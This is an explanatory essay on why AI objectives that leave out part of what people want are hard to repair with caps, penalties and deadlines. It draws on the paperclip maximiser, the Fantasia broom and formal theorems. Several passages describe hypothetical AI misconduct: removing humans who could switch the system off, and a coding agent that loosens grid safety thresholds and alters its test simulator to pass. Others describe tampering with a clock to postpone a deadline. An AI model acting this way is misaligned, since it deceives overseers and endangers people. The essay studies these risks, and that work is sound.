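# Why a nearly right goal is hard to repair by adding constraints

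## The missing "a few" and what it means to patch a goal

People who give an artificial intelligence (AI) system a goal leave out some of what they want. In AI safety, the field that studies how such systems might do serious harm and how to prevent it, the standard example is an order for paperclips. Someone tells a machine to make paperclips and means a few, enough for the desk drawer, but the order sets no upper limit. If this is the machine's only goal, and the machine is capable enough, it keeps making paperclips long after the drawer is full.

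A human assistant asked for paperclips would fill in what the order leaves out. They would understand that it means a box or two, that the effort should be proportionate, so a trip to the shop is fine but a bank loan is not, and that they shouldn't hurt anyone or melt down the office furniture for wire. They know this from living among people who use paperclips, and they act on it because they care at least somewhat about what the other person wanted.

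The natural remedy is to add the missing words, such as by asking for ten paperclips, setting a Friday deadline, or ruling out melting the furniture. Each of these is a patch, a local correction to a goal that removes one bad solution somebody has seen or foreseen. Whether patches repair the goal or leave it open to other bad solutions depends a good deal on what kind of system receives the goal and in what form.

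### Where the examples come from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used the original paperclip story in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to argue that a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. His machine's sole goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and nobody in the paper asks for only a few. Bostrom explains that such a machine might come about if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing its goals. It would then turn the earth, and growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. He also suggests that people could enlist a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request. Paperclips suit the example because they are dull. The Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* entry explains that nobody is likely to build such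 a machine, and that the goal carries little of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning wars.

The modest goal and the order both came later. In a footnote, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) considers an agent whose goal is "to make 32 paperclips" and argues that even this goal need not keep the agent's use of resources small. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, retold the story with a system "instructed to construct paperclips". The familiar tale of a literal-minded machine and a careless request is therefore partly a retelling. Similar stories are older than computers, and the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* points to genies and King Midas.

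In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes one way such a goal can go wrong, which he calls perverse instantiation. The system satisfies the goal as its programmers wrote it but violates what they intended. His example is "Make us smile", which a system could satisfy by paralysing human faces into permanent grins. If the programmers added "without directly interfering with our facial muscles", the system could stimulate the part of the brain that drives those muscles. John Danaher, summarising the chapter for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, says programmers miss such options because people habitually filter them out before consciously considering them, and an AI system may lack that filter.

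A bad solution may also go unnoticed for a long time. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the same book, Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and delivering profits, and its work gets more satisfying as it grows more capable. Then it becomes able to put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Testers who watched the earlier, weaker system would have found nothing to patch.

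Infrastructure profusion, the other category that matters here, covers damage from the means. Bostrom imagines a system with the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, which converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. The proof itself would hurt nobody. In the paperclip case he separates two harms: the excess of paperclips is a perverse instantiation, while the factories that make them are infrastructure profusion. A missing "a few" bears on the excess, and a missing "without going to much trouble" bears on the factories. (Bostrom has a further category, mind crime, for the mistreatment of simulated minds inside the machine. It has little to do with missing qualifiers.)

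Soares brought both strands together in a 2017 talk at Google, available as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps fetching water until it floods the workshop. Unlike the paperclip order, this task has a built-in quantity, because the one cauldron holds only so much, but the instruction still leaves out part of what Mickey wanted. Soares roughly described Mickey's intended goal as filling the cauldron "without being too clever about it or working too hard", and without bad consequences that Mickey had failed to anticipate. The assistant in the paperclip example added much the same limits without being asked.

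### The terms, with the cauldron as the example

An **objective** is the rule that scores a system's outcomes or actions. Soares has Mickey write one for the broom:

$$U_{\text{broom}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \end{cases}$$

The **intended goal** is everything Mickey wanted, including what he did not write down. Soares sketches this too, as a longer list of scores: 1 for a full cauldron, −10 for a flooded workshop, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, "and a whole lot more". The last entry is the problem, because Mickey could not write out everything it covers.

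A **proxy** is an objective that stands in for the intended goal and only partly agrees with it. The broom's score is a good proxy in ordinary conditions. When the cauldron is full, the floor is dry and nothing funny is happening, the broom's rule and Mickey's both give 1. If the cauldron is full but the workshop is flooded, the broom's rule still gives 1, while Mickey's gives −9, assuming the entries in his rule are added together.

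A **constraint** is a condition that a solution must meet whatever its score, and a **penalty** is an amount that the objective subtracts when a condition is broken. The two can lead to different choices, though people often treat them as interchangeable. Suppose the broom can use a ladle or a hose. The ladle gives a 40% chance of a full cauldron by evening and no chance of a flood, while the hose gives a 99% chance of a full cauldron and a 5% chance of a flood. The constraint "no plan that might flood the workshop" rules out the hose, so the broom uses the ladle. If a full cauldron instead scores 1 point and a flood carries a penalty of 10, the ladle scores 0.40 on average and the hose scores 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. The broom then uses the hose, because the better chance of filling the cauldron outweighs the expected penalty.

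The arithmetic in that comparison is how an **expected-utility maximiser** chooses. For each available action it multiplies the score of every possible outcome by the outcome's probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total:

$$\underset{a \in A}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,U \mid a\,\right]$$

where *A* is the set of available actions and *U* is the objective. With a score of 1 or 0, the expected score is simply the probability that the cauldron is full. A broom that maximises it is therefore trying to be as certain as possible of a full cauldron, which leaves a reason to keep checking and topping up a cauldron that already looks full. Soares wrote "sorta-argmax" in his own formula, because no real program has time to evaluate every action. The ideal maximiser is an abstraction, and most of the formal arguments about missing qualifiers concern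 it.

### Why resources help with almost any goal

Bostrom argued in 2012 that even a modest goal often calls for more than modest means. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. Energy and matter can be turned into computers for better planning, backups, or defences against interference, which are as useful for filling a cauldron as for counting grains of sand. In an Oxford University Press interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he pointed out that a paperclip maximiser might remove humans because they could switch it off, and might also have a use for their atoms.

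Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument about resources into a small mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state, and define the agent's utility as the sum of its utilities for the separate regions. The agent's resources determine which actions it can take. Extra resources only add possible actions, so they never lower the highest utility the agent can achieve, and they raise it whenever the best plan includes a step that needs them. An agent with no preference about what happens in some region, such as the one where people live, may therefore still have reason to strip it of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if a project there uses only spare resources and replaces what it consumes, the agent can add it to its plan without losing utility.

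They call their theorems mathematically easy, and trivial to anyone who already found the idea obvious. The results depend mostly on the assumptions that the agent always finds the best feasible plan, that the regions affect one another only through its pool of resources, and that nothing in its utility counts against taking things. Bostrom adds that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks the technology to gather resources easily or faces rivals of similar power. The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected, in remarks that *Superintelligence 12* reproduces, that such scenarios project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. His objection is fair to raise against killer robots in films, but it doesn't apply to this model, because the agent has no appetite for power and takes resources only because its plan goes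 better with them.

### Three settings

So far the objective has been a formula and the system a perfect maximiser of it. This is one of three settings, and people arguing about AI goals often switch between them without saying so.

In the first setting, someone writes an **explicit objective** and an ideal maximiser pursues exactly that. Bostrom's paperclip machine and the broom with its formula are examples. Proofs, or at least tight arguments, are possible here because we know both the objective and how the maximiser chooses. No one has built such a system for open-ended tasks in the physical world.

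In the second, the objective is a **reward used in training**. The broom makes thousands of practice runs, a program gives it a point whenever the cauldron ends up full, and an algorithm adjusts the broom to make whatever earned points more likely. This shapes the broom's behaviour without making the reward its purpose. The broom might end up aiming for full cauldrons, or carrying water whenever it sees a bucket, and in practice the two could look the same. Soares compares this with evolution, which selected human brains only for genetic fitness and produced people who care about love, justice and good food, and who use birth control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, complained in 2022 that the popular paperclip story teaches the wrong lesson. In his version, roughly, the builders were training for something more useful, and the system happened to end up pursuing paperclips.

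In the third setting, a person gives an **instruction in words**, such as "Fill the cauldron", to a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing and so has a great deal of information about cauldrons, floors and what people usually mean. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* used this to defend the goal "Make 10 paperclips and then do nothing", with the added condition that the machine not kill people or otherwise disturb the world. He reasoned that a machine unable to understand the condition could not be trusted to understand "make 10 paperclips" either. He conceded that an AI's original goals do not come in English, which is what separates the other settings from this one. Soares's general reply to such proposals was that a system may have plenty of knowledge about human language in its model of the world, and use all of it to pursue an objective that the knowledge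 does not change.

Soares's reply is sound for a maximiser with a fixed formula. It may not hold for a language model trained to follow instructions, because the developers of such a model are trying to make it act on that knowledge. In his IEET summary, Danaher notes a related criticism from Richard Loosemore, who argues that worries about literal-minded machines assume a kind of AI that nobody has to build.

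A result from one setting can inform another, but only with an argument connecting the two. To apply a theorem about ideal maximisers to a trained system, one would need grounds for thinking that training had produced something close to a maximiser, and for saying what it maximises. In the other direction, a language model that reads "get some paperclips" and orders a single box has shown that it can interpret a request, but we can't derive from its behaviour a formula for "a few" that would be safe to give the broom.

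### The repairs on offer

Most of the proposed repairs come from the same sources as the examples. Bostrom considers asking for at least a million paperclips, exactly a million, or anything from 999,000 to 1,001,000, as well as a system that stops searching once a plan has a 95% chance of success. The notes in *Superintelligence 12* suggest short time horizons, and its commenters suggest caps on energy, computing steps and the area the machine may touch. Soares lists three research problems aimed at formalising "don't try too hard". Mild optimisation would limit how hard a system pursues its goal, conservatism would steer it away from absurd strategies, and impact measures would count its effects on the rest of the world.

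| Repair | With the cauldron | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Fill one cauldron, to the line and no higher | Explicit objective |
| A deadline | Only the water level at six o'clock counts | Explicit objective |
| "Good enough" | Accept any plan with a 95% chance of a full cauldron | Explicit objective |
| Prohibitions | Do not flood the workshop; do not use the hose | Explicit objective or instruction |
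| Limits on side effects and effort | Lose points for every change to the workshop beyond the cauldron; use no more than a set amount of energy | Explicit objective or training reward |
| Corrections to a reward | Take points away after each practice run that ends with a wet floor | Training reward |
| Plainer instructions | "Fill it once, then stop, and leave everything else as it was" | Instruction in words |

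## Why the highest-scoring solution is often an extreme one

People who worry about missing qualifiers argue that leaving a few words out of a goal can do a great deal of damage, because when a system searches for the highest score, anything the score leaves out tends to end up at an extreme. An incomplete goal might still go only slightly wrong. If Mickey forgets to mention the floor, the broom could spill a little water on it, or none.

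In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

He says "often" because the result depends on how the variables are connected. If lowering an unscored variable raises the score a little and makes nothing in the score worse, a maximiser will keep lowering it past moderate values until it reaches a physical limit or further lowering no longer helps. A variable with no connection to the score can stay where it was.

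### Four goods and one budget

Suppose a town has a budget of 100 to divide among clips, water, farmland and roads, and its people want 25 spent on each. They hand the decision to a maximiser whose objective counts only clips. Moving a unit of spending from water, farmland or roads to clips always raises the score, so the highest-scoring split spends all 100 on clips.

Somebody notices that the taps are dry and adds a constraint that at least 25 must be spent on water. The maximiser now chooses (75, 25, 0, 0). It spends exactly the required amount on water, because spending a 26th unit there would mean one fewer clip, and it still spends nothing on farmland or roads.

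How much this patch helps depends on what people lose when a good runs out. The true value of a split could be the sum of the square roots of the four amounts or the sum of their natural logarithms. Both give diminishing returns, so the tenth unit of water is worth less than the first, and both are highest at 25 units each. They differ near zero, where the square root falls only to zero but the logarithm falls without limit. The square root therefore suits goods that people can do without, while the logarithm suits goods like water, whose absence no quantity of clips can make up for.

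| Objective | Best split | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips only | (100, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | −∞ |
| Clips, with 25 for water | (75, 25, 0, 0) | 13.7 | −∞ |
| Clips, with 25 each for water and farmland | (50, 25, 25, 0) | 17.1 | −∞ |
| Clips, with 25 each for water, farmland and roads | (25, 25, 25, 25) | 20 | 12.9 |

With square roots, every patch helps, so someone who fixes problems as they appear will see steady progress, but no patch helps with logarithms until someone has named every omission. The town has only four goods, so its people can tell when they have named them all, but nobody has a complete list of what matters in the world at large.

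An objective that rewards water as well as clips still doesn't protect the goods it leaves out. If the score is the square root of clips plus the square root of water, the maximiser chooses (50, 50, 0, 0), with equal amounts of clips and water and none of the other two goods.

A cap does much better in this example. If the objective stops counting at 25 clips, (25, 25, 25, 25) and (100, 0, 0, 0) have the same score, so the maximiser gains nothing by taking units from water or the other two goods that the objective never mentions. The cap doesn't guarantee the intended split, since the other 75 units can go anywhere without changing the score, but a system that leaves things alone when it is indifferent would do no harm. The cap works this well because 25 units of spending are certain to yield 25 clips. If the count is uncertain, spare resources become useful again, just as the broom in MIRI's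 talk keeps working when it is already 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full.

### Edge instantiation and what it assumes

Yudkowsky calls this general tendency edge instantiation. *Edge instantiation*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote much of the AI material, defines it as a hypothesis about advanced systems. The hypothesis is that for most objectives people might write or teach, the maximum lies at an edge of the solution space and looks like a "weird extreme" to the people who asked.

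Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, proposed giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, learned from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The objective rewards the number of smiles regardless of size. More faces fit if each is smaller, so the highest-scoring solution uses the smallest face that still counts as a smile.

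Arbital distinguishes this problem from the vagueness of the word "smile". Vagueness alone means that many different things qualify, and a random pick from among them might be odd or ordinary. A maximiser instead picks whichever qualifying thing scores highest, which is systematically unlike the typical case people had in mind.

The entry also calls the problem patch-resistant, meaning that simple corrections move it elsewhere without removing it. In the town's budget, for example, the best split after the water patch is again as lopsided as the rules allow.

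One of the two assumptions behind the hypothesis is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's name for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the thesis were false, and a clever enough system came to want what its makers meant, omissions from the stated goal would not matter, because the system would fill them in and act on them. Some critics expect this. The thesis holds by definition for an ideal maximiser, but whether it holds for trained systems depends on their training.

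The other assumption is that human values are complex. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky imagines programmers who must finish an AI system before running it, with no later chance for it to learn from people. He argues that its objective would have to contain a large amount of data for the system to act even adequately. If human values were simple, someone could write them down in full, and the highest-scoring outcome would be the best one, however strange it looked.

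The evidence for this is mostly a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, friendship, freedom and novelty. Arbital's *Complexity of value* points out that the items don't seem to reduce to one another, and claims that nobody could encode the list in a page of computer code. It concedes that settling the matter requires first settling what makes something valuable at all. Still, it is hard to deny the weaker claim that people want more than one thing, and that several of those things, such as friendship, have no obvious short definition.

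The claim that human values form a long list is separate from the claim that omitting one of them would be disastrous. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* calls the second claim fragility of value and compares it to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect you to somebody 90% similar to your friend. Its example is a future that keeps every human value except novelty, in which people might replay a single optimal experience forever. The town's budget also shows the difference between the two claims. Its people value four goods under either formula, so their values are equally complex, but the loss from omitting one good is moderate under square roots and total under logarithms.

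*But exactly how complex and fragile*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts the fragility claim. It argues that the usual examples leave some value out entirely and assume that one system quickly takes over the world and keeps its first set of values for good. Values learned from data might instead be slightly wrong in many places without leaving anything out entirely, and the essay guesses that such errors would do far less harm than the gaps in a hand-written list.

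The budget example gives this objection some support. Suppose the learned objective includes all four goods and uses logarithms, but weights them 30, 25, 25 and 20 per cent where people would weight them equally. The maximiser then chooses (30, 25, 25, 20), and the true value falls only from 12.88 to 12.83. But suppose the objective has the same weights and adds up the weighted amounts with no diminishing returns. Clips have the largest weight, so the maximiser puts all 100 units into clips. An objective can therefore include every good and still lead to an extreme solution if it is wrong about how quickly people get enough of each one. Whether learned values are safe depends on the kind of errors they contain as well as the size of those errors.

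### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the budget example into a general result. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and the person's utility *U* rises with each of them. The constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 on the state of the world *s* represents limited resources. *C* also rises with every attribute, so increasing one eventually means reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

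The person cannot write down all *L* attributes, so the robot gets a proxy that depends on only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). The proxy must strictly increase with each attribute it includes. The robot changes the world gradually, through feasible states only, and in the long run it raises the proxy as high as possible. The model makes no other assumptions about how the robot works.

A preliminary theorem shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the goal doesn't mention ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of these attributes slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal does mention, just as it could move one unit from roads to clips. This would raise its score, so the state would not have been final.

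That need not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. Pick any level of utility *u*, however low, and consider the states that are both possible and at least that good:

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

Suppose that this set is compact for every *u*, meaning here that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then a robot optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility down to *u* or lower, provided that at least one attribute the proxy omits has a low enough minimum value.

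The proof starts from the acceptable state with the highest proxy score, which exists because the set of acceptable states is compact. If an unmentioned attribute is not already at its floor, lowering it a little and raising a mentioned one gives a feasible state with a higher proxy score than any acceptable state. The robot pushes the proxy towards its maximum, so its score eventually exceeds that of every acceptable state, and from then on the world is in an unacceptable state.

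The converse is also part of the theorem. If the set is not compact for some *u*, there is an incomplete proxy and a path for the robot along which the proxy gets as high as it can while utility keeps returning to *u* or higher.

Square roots and logarithms give different results because only square roots have a floor. With square roots, the town can never do worse than 10, which happens when every other good is at zero. If each attribute is instead the logarithm of what the town spends on a good, it can fall without limit as spending approaches zero, and the theorem applies in full.

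The paper's own example, a system that recommends content to users, has the milder form. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Treating each square as an amount spent makes this the same problem as the town's budget with square-root value. An objective that adds up only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or community well-being, for a total of 14.1 where 20 was possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever pair of attributes the designer chooses. A designer who checked only the early rise would conclude that the objective worked. But the damage in this example has a limit, and the theorem's arbitrarily large losses require attributes that can keep getting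 worse.

The theorem's other assumptions also leave room for repairs. A proxy that stops rising after 25 clips is not strictly increasing, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also assumes that the robot keeps optimising one fixed proxy indefinitely, and the paper's remedies drop either the fixed proxy or the indefinite optimisation.

Suppose a town spends 10 on clips, 20 on water, 30 on farmland and 40 on roads, and the value of each is the square root of the amount spent on it. A robot's objective covers only clips and roads. One remedy is to make the robot hold everything the objective omits at its current level. The robot then moves 15 from roads to clips, so that each gets 25. Its score and the town's utility rise together, because water and farmland have not changed. But it is hard to make a robot leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

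The other remedy is to let the person change the objective, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing. A robot might destroy a vast amount of farmland for a trivial gain in clips before the next check, and the safest response to such a robot is to switch it off at once and get no benefit. The guarantee therefore also assumes that the robot is efficient, taking from unmentioned goods only as much as its gains require, and that the person chooses the goods for which an extra unit of resources currently adds most to utility. In the town, that good is clips, since there are only 10. For a while, each unit of resources moved to clips adds more utility there than it did in its previous use. The person has to step in before that stops being true, so the robot must not work faster than people can react or interfere with their ability to change its objective.

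Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the objective covers only the good that matters most and the good that matters least, and the robot holds everything else fixed. In the town, the first step evens out clips and roads at 25 each. The second does the same for water and farmland, which gives the town its ideal split. This procedure provably converges to the best state whenever utility and the constraint are suitably smooth and well-shaped.

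This is encouraging, but it requires a lot of the person, who has to know at each step which of all the goods matters most. The model limits how much a person can write into an objective but not what they can notice, so it is much more useful to a designer who knows about community well-being but can't measure it than to one who has never thought of it.

### How much would a safe objective have to say?

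Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument by counting information instead of attributes. They accept that a designer who has identified a bad outcome can usually rule it out with a patch, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

One example is a very capable coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is scored on how few power cuts occur and whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts come from protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent would be safe here because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

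The model compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot whose controls are set at random falls over and lies there, which is useless and harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen function of its camera images rearranges the world to suit that function, and the result is probably terrible. The authors call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*† somewhere between these two levels. They then prove that an objective which keeps a perfect maximiser above the threshold must satisfy

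$$\text{bits needed}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(b)\right)$$

The left side is the information the objective carries about what the designer wants. On the right, *b* is a baseline close to zero, calculated from the results of maximising an arbitrary objective, and *d*<sub>KL</sub>, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The number *p* is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome if it tries. It matters because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the designer has to describe alternatives. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the list needs about a million entries.

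The paper's estimate for the coding agent is terabytes to describe a single outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. That is probably too high for what the formula measures. The formula counts only the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which is less than a full description whenever many outcomes are safe. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 and a *p* of one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which no designer would find prohibitive. The theorem shows a serious obstacle only if safe outcomes are far rarer or far harder to reach than these numbers assume, and it doesn't establish whether they are.

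It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a similar one. This is a strong assumption, because ordinary prohibitions work by covering many similar cases at once. Marklund and colleagues relax it by sorting outcomes into groups, with perfect generalisation within a group and none between groups. They argue that the bound can stay just as large, since a whole group may be no easier to reach than a single member of it. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work, although how well the bound applies in practice depends heavily on them.

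A more hopeful theorem shows that, however little information an objective carries, some version of it does better than acting blindly, provided that the agent optimises it only weakly and stays close to a harmless default. The proof shows that a suitable degree of optimisation exists, but not how to find it or that the gain will be large. In experiments with learned rewards, more optimisation similarly helps up to a point and then hurts.

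The paper says that its results cover any objective that modern AI development produces. This claim does not extend to every system trained on those objectives. The paper notes that a system is not explicitly maximising anything once its training has ended, and it leaves open when such a system is safe.

### When maximising does no harm

These arguments apply only when the goal omits something that matters, pursuing the goal competes with that thing for resources, and the optimiser has a wide choice of actions. If any of these conditions is missing, maximising the goal can be safe.

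Sometimes the score contains everything that matters. A program that can only affect the Go board can maximise its chance of winning, because nobody wants anything else from it there. The same score would be incomplete if the program could also affect its opponent's health. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) accepts fixed objectives where people can state the relevant aims completely and correctly within the machine's scope of action. He thinks there is very little chance of doing so once a capable system leaves the laboratory.

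The omitted goods may also not compete with the scored ones. If the town's water had its own budget, which nobody could spend on clips, the clip maximiser would leave it alone. Some omitted goods help the maximiser. If the factory can't ship clips without roads, the maximiser will pay for roads, but only as many as it needs for the clips. This protection weakens as a system becomes able to affect more of the world, because almost everything people value uses matter, energy or space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares showed how an agent can have a use for a region's resources even when its objective doesn't depend on what happens there.

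The optimiser may also have few options. If the town's rules allow only (25, 25, 25, 25), (20, 30, 25, 25) and (30, 25, 25, 20), a clip maximiser chooses the last. If value to the town is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, the town still gets 19.95 out of 20. Many existing optimisers are harmless because their options are limited, so their good record is only weak evidence that the same objective would be safe with more options, as in Bostrom's story of the system that pleases its sponsor.

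## Adding a number, a deadline or a "good enough"

The simplest repair for "make paperclips" is to say how many. A cap on clips worked well in the town's budget, where the count was never in doubt. But real paperclips can come out bent, and a machine that has made ten can check the count only through its sensors and memory, both of which can fail.

Adding a number, a deadline or a "good enough" to a goal works differently when the machine can be wrong about its own results. The analysis below applies to an ideal or nearly ideal maximiser with an explicit objective. Experiments are needed to find out how a language model would interpret an order for ten paperclips.

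### At least ten, exactly a million, roughly a million

Suppose the order is for at least ten clips, and the objective scores 1 if ten sound clips exist and 0 if they don't. An expected-utility maximiser picks whatever makes ten sound clips most probable. If each clip has a 1% chance of being faulty, a batch of ten contains ten good ones 90.4% of the time. A batch of eleven contains at least ten good ones 99.5% of the time, and a batch of twelve 99.98% of the time. A person would stop after a spare or two, but the maximiser keeps going because every further spare raises the probability a little and the score doesn't penalise spares.

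Asking for "exactly a million" clips adds the missing upper limit. One clip too many now ruins the result, so the agent doesn't overproduce and puts its effort into checking instead. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an AI may never completely rule out that it hallucinated the million clips, or that its memories of making them are false. Continuing to check may therefore always have a higher expected score than stopping. *Superintelligence 12* gives the same argument for an agent whose only goal is to make ten. The agent could build better instruments, then computers to analyse their readings, then power stations for the computers, so a goal that seemed to limit itself could again lead to infrastructure profusion.

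Asking for a range instead of an exact number takes care of small errors, which are most of what a factory manager would worry about. If one paperclip in ten thousand is faulty, a run of a million contains about a hundred faulty clips. That makes it very unlikely that a factory will deliver exactly a million good clips without a full inspection, but it makes no difference to an order for anything from 999,000 to 1,001,000. A range does little about errors that affect the whole count at once, such as a camera stuck on an old image, a corrupted memory, or a mistaken idea of what a paperclip is. Because those errors remain possible, the agent still has a reason to keep checking, though it has less to check than before.

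### What a recount is worth

How strong is that reason? Suppose the agent has finished an order for exactly a million clips, and it puts the chance of an undiscovered error at 0.001. Each recount finds half of the remaining errors and lets the agent correct them. (The correcting is essential. Looking at the clips doesn't change how many there are, so a check that could never lead to a repair would add nothing to the expected score.) The *n*th recount then adds

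$$\frac{0.001}{2^{n}}$$

to the chance of success. The first adds 0.0005, the second 0.00025 and the sixth about 0.0000156. The gain never reaches zero, so an agent with nothing else in its score recounts for ever.

Now suppose we subtract 0.00001 for each recount. The sixth recount still adds more than that, but the seventh would add only 0.0000078, so the agent stops after six. The exact size of the penalty hardly matters, since even one a hundred times smaller would make the agent stop after thirteen.

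This is a good answer to the picture of a machine that endlessly counts paperclips, and it shows why a **bounded utility**, a score with an upper limit, is useful. Once the clips are probably there, the agent can gain at most another 0.001, so it would reject any plan with a penalty above 0.001, however many clips the plan might add. Without the upper limit, the same penalty would be trivial beside the value of the billions of extra clips that a drastic plan could produce. The bound allows small penalties to rule out such plans, but those penalties still have to be added separately.

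One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* objected that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. That is probably true, but the bill goes to the machine's owner. It affects the machine's choices only if the objective includes it, or if the machine expects the owner to respond in a way that would lower its score.

People have many such reasons to hold back because they care about other things, while the agent has only the ones its designer wrote down. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, someone who has counted a box of paperclips twice stops because they have other things to do, such as eating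 lunch.

Suppose the designer added a penalty for using electricity. After its six recounts, the agent works out how to build a scanner that would catch 99% of the remaining errors using the same electricity as one recount. The best site is a wheat field. The scanner adds 0.0000155 to the chance of success and incurs a penalty of 0.00001, so the agent builds it without taking the wheat into account. The designer could add a penalty covering farmland, then one covering rivers, then one covering the people who live near the rivers. For the recount example to end safely in general, the penalties must cover everything that checking might damage or use up, which is most of what "without harm" was short for.

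Giving the agent several goals doesn't necessarily help either. An agent that wants ten clips, a stapler and a full bottle of ink can be unsure whether it has each one, and a larger laboratory would help it check all three. Pursuing one goal limits the pursuit of another only when it uses up something the other requires.

### Deadlines

A deadline removes the benefit of checking, so nobody has to set a penalty for it. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft that uses decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for her to improve her own mind, develop advanced technology or hoard resources, because any of these would delay the delivery.

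The errand example relies on a distinction between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Gallow grants that being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failing. Bostrom predicts that agents will pursue resources because resources are useful, but this ignores the drawbacks of pursuing them.

The milk errand, though, still gives Sia no point at which to stop, because "as soon as possible" only sets how fast she should go. Suppose her score starts at 1 and halves with every hour of delay, so that milk after one hour scores 0.5. She delivers the carton in an hour, but there is one chance in a thousand that it contains something else. If she can discover this and bring real milk by the end of the third hour, she scores 0.125 in that case instead of 0, which adds 0.000125 to her expected score.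 So even after the customer has received the milk promptly and harmlessly, Sia has the same reason to build laboratories as the paperclip maker had.

Adding "in the next ten minutes" solves this problem, because once the ten minutes are up, nothing Sia does can change her score and further checking has no value. An order for a million paperclips by midnight works the same way. The number makes surplus clips worthless, and the deadline does the same for checks after midnight. Both limits are needed. An agent told only to make a million clips could keep checking forever, and one told to make as many as possible by midnight would be rewarded for whatever it could do to the world by then to make more.

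Before the deadline, the agent can still check and build. The deadline is meant to leave too little time for any large project to be worthwhile, and *Superintelligence 12* notes that short horizons make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable than getting on with the task. The faster the agent can build, the shorter the horizon has to be. But the task limits how short a useful horizon can be, because a one-day horizon would barely hinder a paperclip factory but would make an agent useless for planning a railway. Someone could divide the railway into one-day pieces, but then a person would have to do the long-range planning that the agent was meant to do.

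A deadline also removes the agent's reason to control what its actions cause afterwards. If the broom's score depends only on the water level at six o'clock, it has no reason to turn off the tap at six. Similarly, a machine that builds copies of itself to meet a quota by a deadline has no reason to shut them down afterwards. A short deadline can also lead the agent to choose worse means. The ladle had only a 40% chance of filling the cauldron by evening, but given until the next morning, it might have done nearly as well as the hose. And if the system reads the time from a computer clock that it can alter, it can postpone the deadline indefinitely.

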